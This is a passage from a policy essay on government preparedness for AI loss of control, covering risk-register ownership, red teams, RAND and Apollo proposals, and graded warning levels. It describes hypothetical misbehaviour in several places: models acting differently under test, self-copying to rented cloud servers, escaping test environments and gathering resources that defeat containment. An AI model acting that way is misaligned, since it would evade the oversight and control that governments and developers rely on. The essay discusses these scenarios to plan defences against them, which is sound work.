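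The British government's example of risk ownership is a national power outage. A minister explained in a June 2026 debate that the energy department leads on this risk from assessment to recovery (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Nobody has an equivalent job for an AI system that escapes control.

A catastrophic rating would give AI misalignment a board and a central plan as well as an owner. The UK Government reports that the Cabinet Office and lead departments jointly chair boards for catastrophic risks, and that these boards can take problems to the ministers' committee on resilience. The Cabinet Office has also written a central plan for each such risk, with rough thresholds for when it would take over the response. These arrangements might be more useful than the public listing in an emergency that could affect several departments within hours.

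| | Dissent office in an intelligence agency | Red team writing for ministers | Register entry with an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the estimate | "The rival may be ahead because it skips tests." | "Which tests will we skip, and who can stop the systems?" | "Speeding up raises the likelihood from 4% to 6%." |
| Main readers | Analysts and the agency's chief | Ministers | Cabinet Office, departments and local planners |
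| Who has to answer | The head of analysis, if a rule requires it | The minister who proposed speeding up | The lead department, which must have a plan |
| Owner of the hazard | No | No | Yes |
| Regular assessment | Only when an estimate raises the subject | Only if the team's programme includes it | Yes |
| Resources | A few officers | Borrowed experts | The department's existing staff, with no guaranteed money |
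| Duty to respond | Weak | Potentially strong | Covers planning, but no minister has to answer for this particular risk |

Of the three, only the register entry gives the hazard an owner and a regular assessment, so a government that wants just one should choose the entry. It would still be weak by itself. Raine (2021) warned in *Half of the National Risk Register is Missing*, after the first year of COVID-19, that having a good register is not the same as managing risks well. A red team could add the argument missing from the entry.

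### RAND Europe's work on preparing for loss of control

Few of the recent proposals would create a dissent body or a register entry. Most concern the planning and reporting that an owner would need to organise.

The British government commissioned the most thorough of them, according to the House of Lords Library. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found gaps at three stages of a response.

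- **Detection:** Experts disagree about which AI abilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs are. Governments rely on the companies' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely check, and a model may behave differently in a test.
- **Escalation:** The companies' safety frameworks take different approaches, and no clear threshold determines when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
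- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making companies report incidents. They want companies to write escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare fast ways to contain a system. Much of this would improve regular assessment of the risk. But the main recommendations address governments and developers in general, so a government could accept them all and still have to decide which department was responsible.

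Even defining loss of control has proved difficult. In February 2026, seven months after the RAND Europe report, an MP asked the science department how it defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan described government research in reply but gave no definition. By then the term already appeared in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out.

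RAND Europe later tested how senior officials would cope with an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second round, a competing model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download.

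The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Because the state had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, acting against the company meant admitting a failure of government.

That problem is directly relevant to the estimate about the rival. A government that has just paid a national company to speed up will find it harder to stop that company, which is a good reason to settle the thresholds before spending the money.

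### Other proposals from 2025 and 2026

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest planning without first estimating how likely each crisis is. They would collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what a government must be able to do in each. If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, and an agency with the legal power to have the computers shut down would have to take charge.

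Their pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 at once and had no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the response. The team rated the capabilities itself, with no more than two raters for each, so the numbers are only illustrative. But their first recommendation, to name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, would require few resources and doesn't depend on the numbers.

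The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained in 2023 that the register's acute risks did not include AI. Its September 2025 proposals, which Gevao summarises for the law firm Burges Salmon, include compulsory reporting of serious incidents and a national AI security strategy. Apollo Research (2025) proposes giving companies 24 hours to report an incident to a government agency, which would coordinate the response across departments. These proposals would create duties for companies and a place in government to receive reports, but a department would still have to take responsibility for the risk between incidents.

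More than 125 British lawmakers support a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to formally recognise superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Recognition alone would meet none of the four tests of standing. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign, also wants heavy investment in British AI because she thinks the country is being left behind, so people who fear losing control of AI may also fear falling behind in developing it.

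In Australia, The Strategist says that nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI and that the national security community should handle unlikely catastrophes. It recommends an Australian AI institute to test models, broader critical infrastructure laws, and diplomacy to calm the race between the United States and China. An Australian government that took all this advice would have an alternative to speeding up, which the estimate describes as the only response to a rival's lead.

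Of these governments, China has come closest to an all-hazards listing for AI. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But "AI security" could mean attacks that use AI rather than misalignment, and the listing doesn't show who would have to do what.

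*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a way to check whether a country has done more than list AI as a risk. Its three questions are whether the country's emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, and whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. These questions are useful because outsiders can answer them from public records, but a country could meet all three criteria by preparing only for hackers and not for misaligned AI.

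Chatham House (2026) is pessimistic about making much progress before a disaster. It argues that lasting systems of governance rarely come from foresight alone, and cites the nuclear safety rules that followed Chernobyl and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis. If that is right, the realistic aim is to draft a risk-register entry and name its owner in advance, so that ministers don't have to do so during a crisis.

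### Where the designs could fail

Any of these bodies could become a ritual. The dissent office might write its annual paper on AI, everyone might praise it, and ministers might still speed up AI development as planned, much as Johnson's colleagues listened politely to George Ball and then escalated the war in Vietnam. No safeguard fully prevents this, but requiring ministers to state in writing which of the red team's points changed their decision can make the ritual harder to keep up.

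A more specific worry is that security officials will turn misalignment into misuse by enemies. There is good evidence for it:

- Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. Of these, 72% put misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats.
- RAND Europe's exercises used criminals as the cause of the crisis, and Apollo Research's example of an incident is someone using AI to help build a biological weapon.
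- Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning system were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials prepared.

But when asked directly, the same practitioners gave a median estimate of a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, but they had not overlooked the danger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey and may have influenced who took part.

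The best protection is to give loss of control and misuse separate entries in the risk register. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analysing them under separate frameworks. The remedies also differ, since police can arrest a hacker but an escaped AI agent has to be found and shut down. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. If it would be impossible, the only useful preparation is to limit what an AI system could attack.

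In Britain, the classification of AI as a chronic risk is a further obstacle because it carries no duty to plan for an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues think the only working route left for AI emergency planning is the government's review of its own response capabilities.

Labelling a risk chronic doesn't prevent all serious work on it. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) describes how a national security assessment of ecosystem collapse, a slow danger, led to a three-year research programme on early warning. But research doesn't replace an emergency plan. Officials could keep AI's slow effects in the chronic analysis and give sudden loss of control its own acute entry, just as they already treat climate change as chronic and floods as acute.

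Secrecy could make an entry nearly useless to people outside government. If loss of control appeared only in the classified assessment, AI companies could not learn what the government expected of them, and independent researchers could not check the score. But an accident scenario doesn't reveal any spy's identity. Mengesha and colleagues built theirs from published sources, and suggest that allies could exchange such scenarios without the usual problems of classified material. They accept that publishing gaps in a country's defences has a downside, but think an adversary could work out most of them anyway.

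Many officials also lack the expertise to assess advanced AI. Britain is better placed than most countries. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The institute also employed a senior adviser, Peter Wallich, to help prepare the rest of the government for advanced AI, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Some preparation, such as planning how a hospital would work without its computers, mostly requires knowledge of hospitals rather than of AI.

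Deciding who should own the risk is harder. Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the National Resilience Committee (2026) that departments should plan for emergencies in their own sectors, because a separate body would lack their specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, added that people would pass their responsibilities on to any new local structures the government created.

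These are good arguments for making the AI Security Institute an adviser rather than the owner. But they don't settle who the owner should be, because AI has no natural sector and the department that knew most about it was abolished that same month. In March 2026, a UK Parliament joint committee had already found a "distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. The Cabinet Office may be the best choice for now, since loss of control could affect every sector.

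Finally, repeated warnings may dull people's attention even when every warning is correct. Suppose a serious loss of control has a 3% chance of happening each year. The chance that ten annual warnings will pass without one is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

Most offices that accurately warned of AI misalignment for a decade would seem to have been wrong all along. The Israeli army misjudged a warning in this way in 2023, when it treated an April alert about Hamas as a false alarm. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* compares the AI incidents of 2026 with the signals before September 11, and argues that the incidents are easy to dismiss because they did no serious harm.

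Graded warning levels would help more than repeated alarms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes levels like those used in intelligence work. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large-scale. A routine report that the level is unchanged would take a minute to read, and a rise would stand out. Levels would also suit people who doubt the danger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* judges loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible so far, but recommends treating that judgment as a baseline for monitoring, not as a limit on how large the risk could become.

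### The hawk's case for speed

A hawk could object that all three designs are biased towards delay, because they record the dangers of going fast but not those of going slowly. Going slowly could let a rival take the lead in AI and use it to coerce other countries. The rival might also be more careless, and an AI system that escaped there would endanger other countries too.

The last point can justify speed even for someone who cares only about loss of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the leading country will build a system dangerous enough to matter. The overall chance of losing control is then

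P(rival leads) × rival's risk + P(own country leads) × own risk.

| Choice | Chance the rival leads | Rival's risk of losing control | Own risk of losing control | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present pace | 40% | 8% | 3% | 5.0% |
| Speed up with a little less care | 30% | 8% | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Speed up with much less care | 30% | 8% | 4% | 5.2% |
| Speed up with a little less care, and the rival rushes too | 30% | 10% | 3.5% | 5.5% |

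The hawk is right if speeding up sacrifices little safety and the rival doesn't react. If the rival cuts corners in response, speeding up makes everyone less safe. The disagreement depends largely on these two conditions, and officials can investigate both. People who test AI systems can estimate how much safety the faster schedule would sacrifice, and intelligence analysts can study how the rival has reacted to earlier changes of pace.

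Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI's value to a country will depend partly on how well the country manages incidents, so a later adopter that handles the risks better could overtake an early leader. This is plausible if the competition lasts for decades, as it did with electricity. It won't persuade a hawk who thinks that the first country with a superhuman system will gain a lasting advantage.

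Hawks, who in this case argue for speed, deserve the same hearing as everyone else and may need protection to get it. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the practitioners leaned towards caution, and 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. On a panel of such people, a hawk would be the dissenter. Leaving hawks off the panel would repeat Team B's mistake of one-sided membership, in the opposite direction.

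### Features that might help

The best evidence supports choosing members who really hold the minority view, although none of the experiments on sincere dissent involved ministers or decisions about AI. For the estimate about the rival, the government could ask candidates privately whether the country should go faster or slower, and appoint some who gave each answer.

The case for a written duty to respond rests on a few historical episodes, mainly the Israeli office's unanswered papers. These episodes suggest that the duty needs a penalty. For instance, the Cabinet Office could send a parliamentary committee a list of overdue replies every three months. Nobody has tested whether that would improve decisions, but it would show which ministers were not answering.

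The case for outside appointment rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Team B is evidence that outsiders can all share one bias, so it matters who picks them. Ministers could choose half of the panel and a parliamentary committee the other half. Loss of control would also qualify for scrutiny by Britain's planned independent panels if officials listed it and rated it highly enough.

The English councils' complaint about Exercise Alice is a little testimony in favour of publication. The annual resilience statement to Parliament would be a convenient place to briefly describe each catastrophic risk, but a minister free to choose the subjects may prefer others. The UK Defence Journal reported that the first statement announced the largest home defence exercise in decades, to prepare for international hostilities.

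Linking dissent to the register's scores is the most promising of these ideas and the least tested. Each year, the red team would give its own range for the likelihood of loss of control. If the owner said 1–5% and the team said 5–15%, the register would show both ranges, and the owner would have to explain the difference. A decision to speed up AI development would trigger the same comparison immediately.

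A red team might exaggerate to force a reply. To discourage this, the Cabinet Office could also ask both sides to forecast smaller events, such as how many AI agents will escape their test environments in the next year. After a few years ministers would know whose forecasts were more accurate, although skill at predicting small escapes may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.
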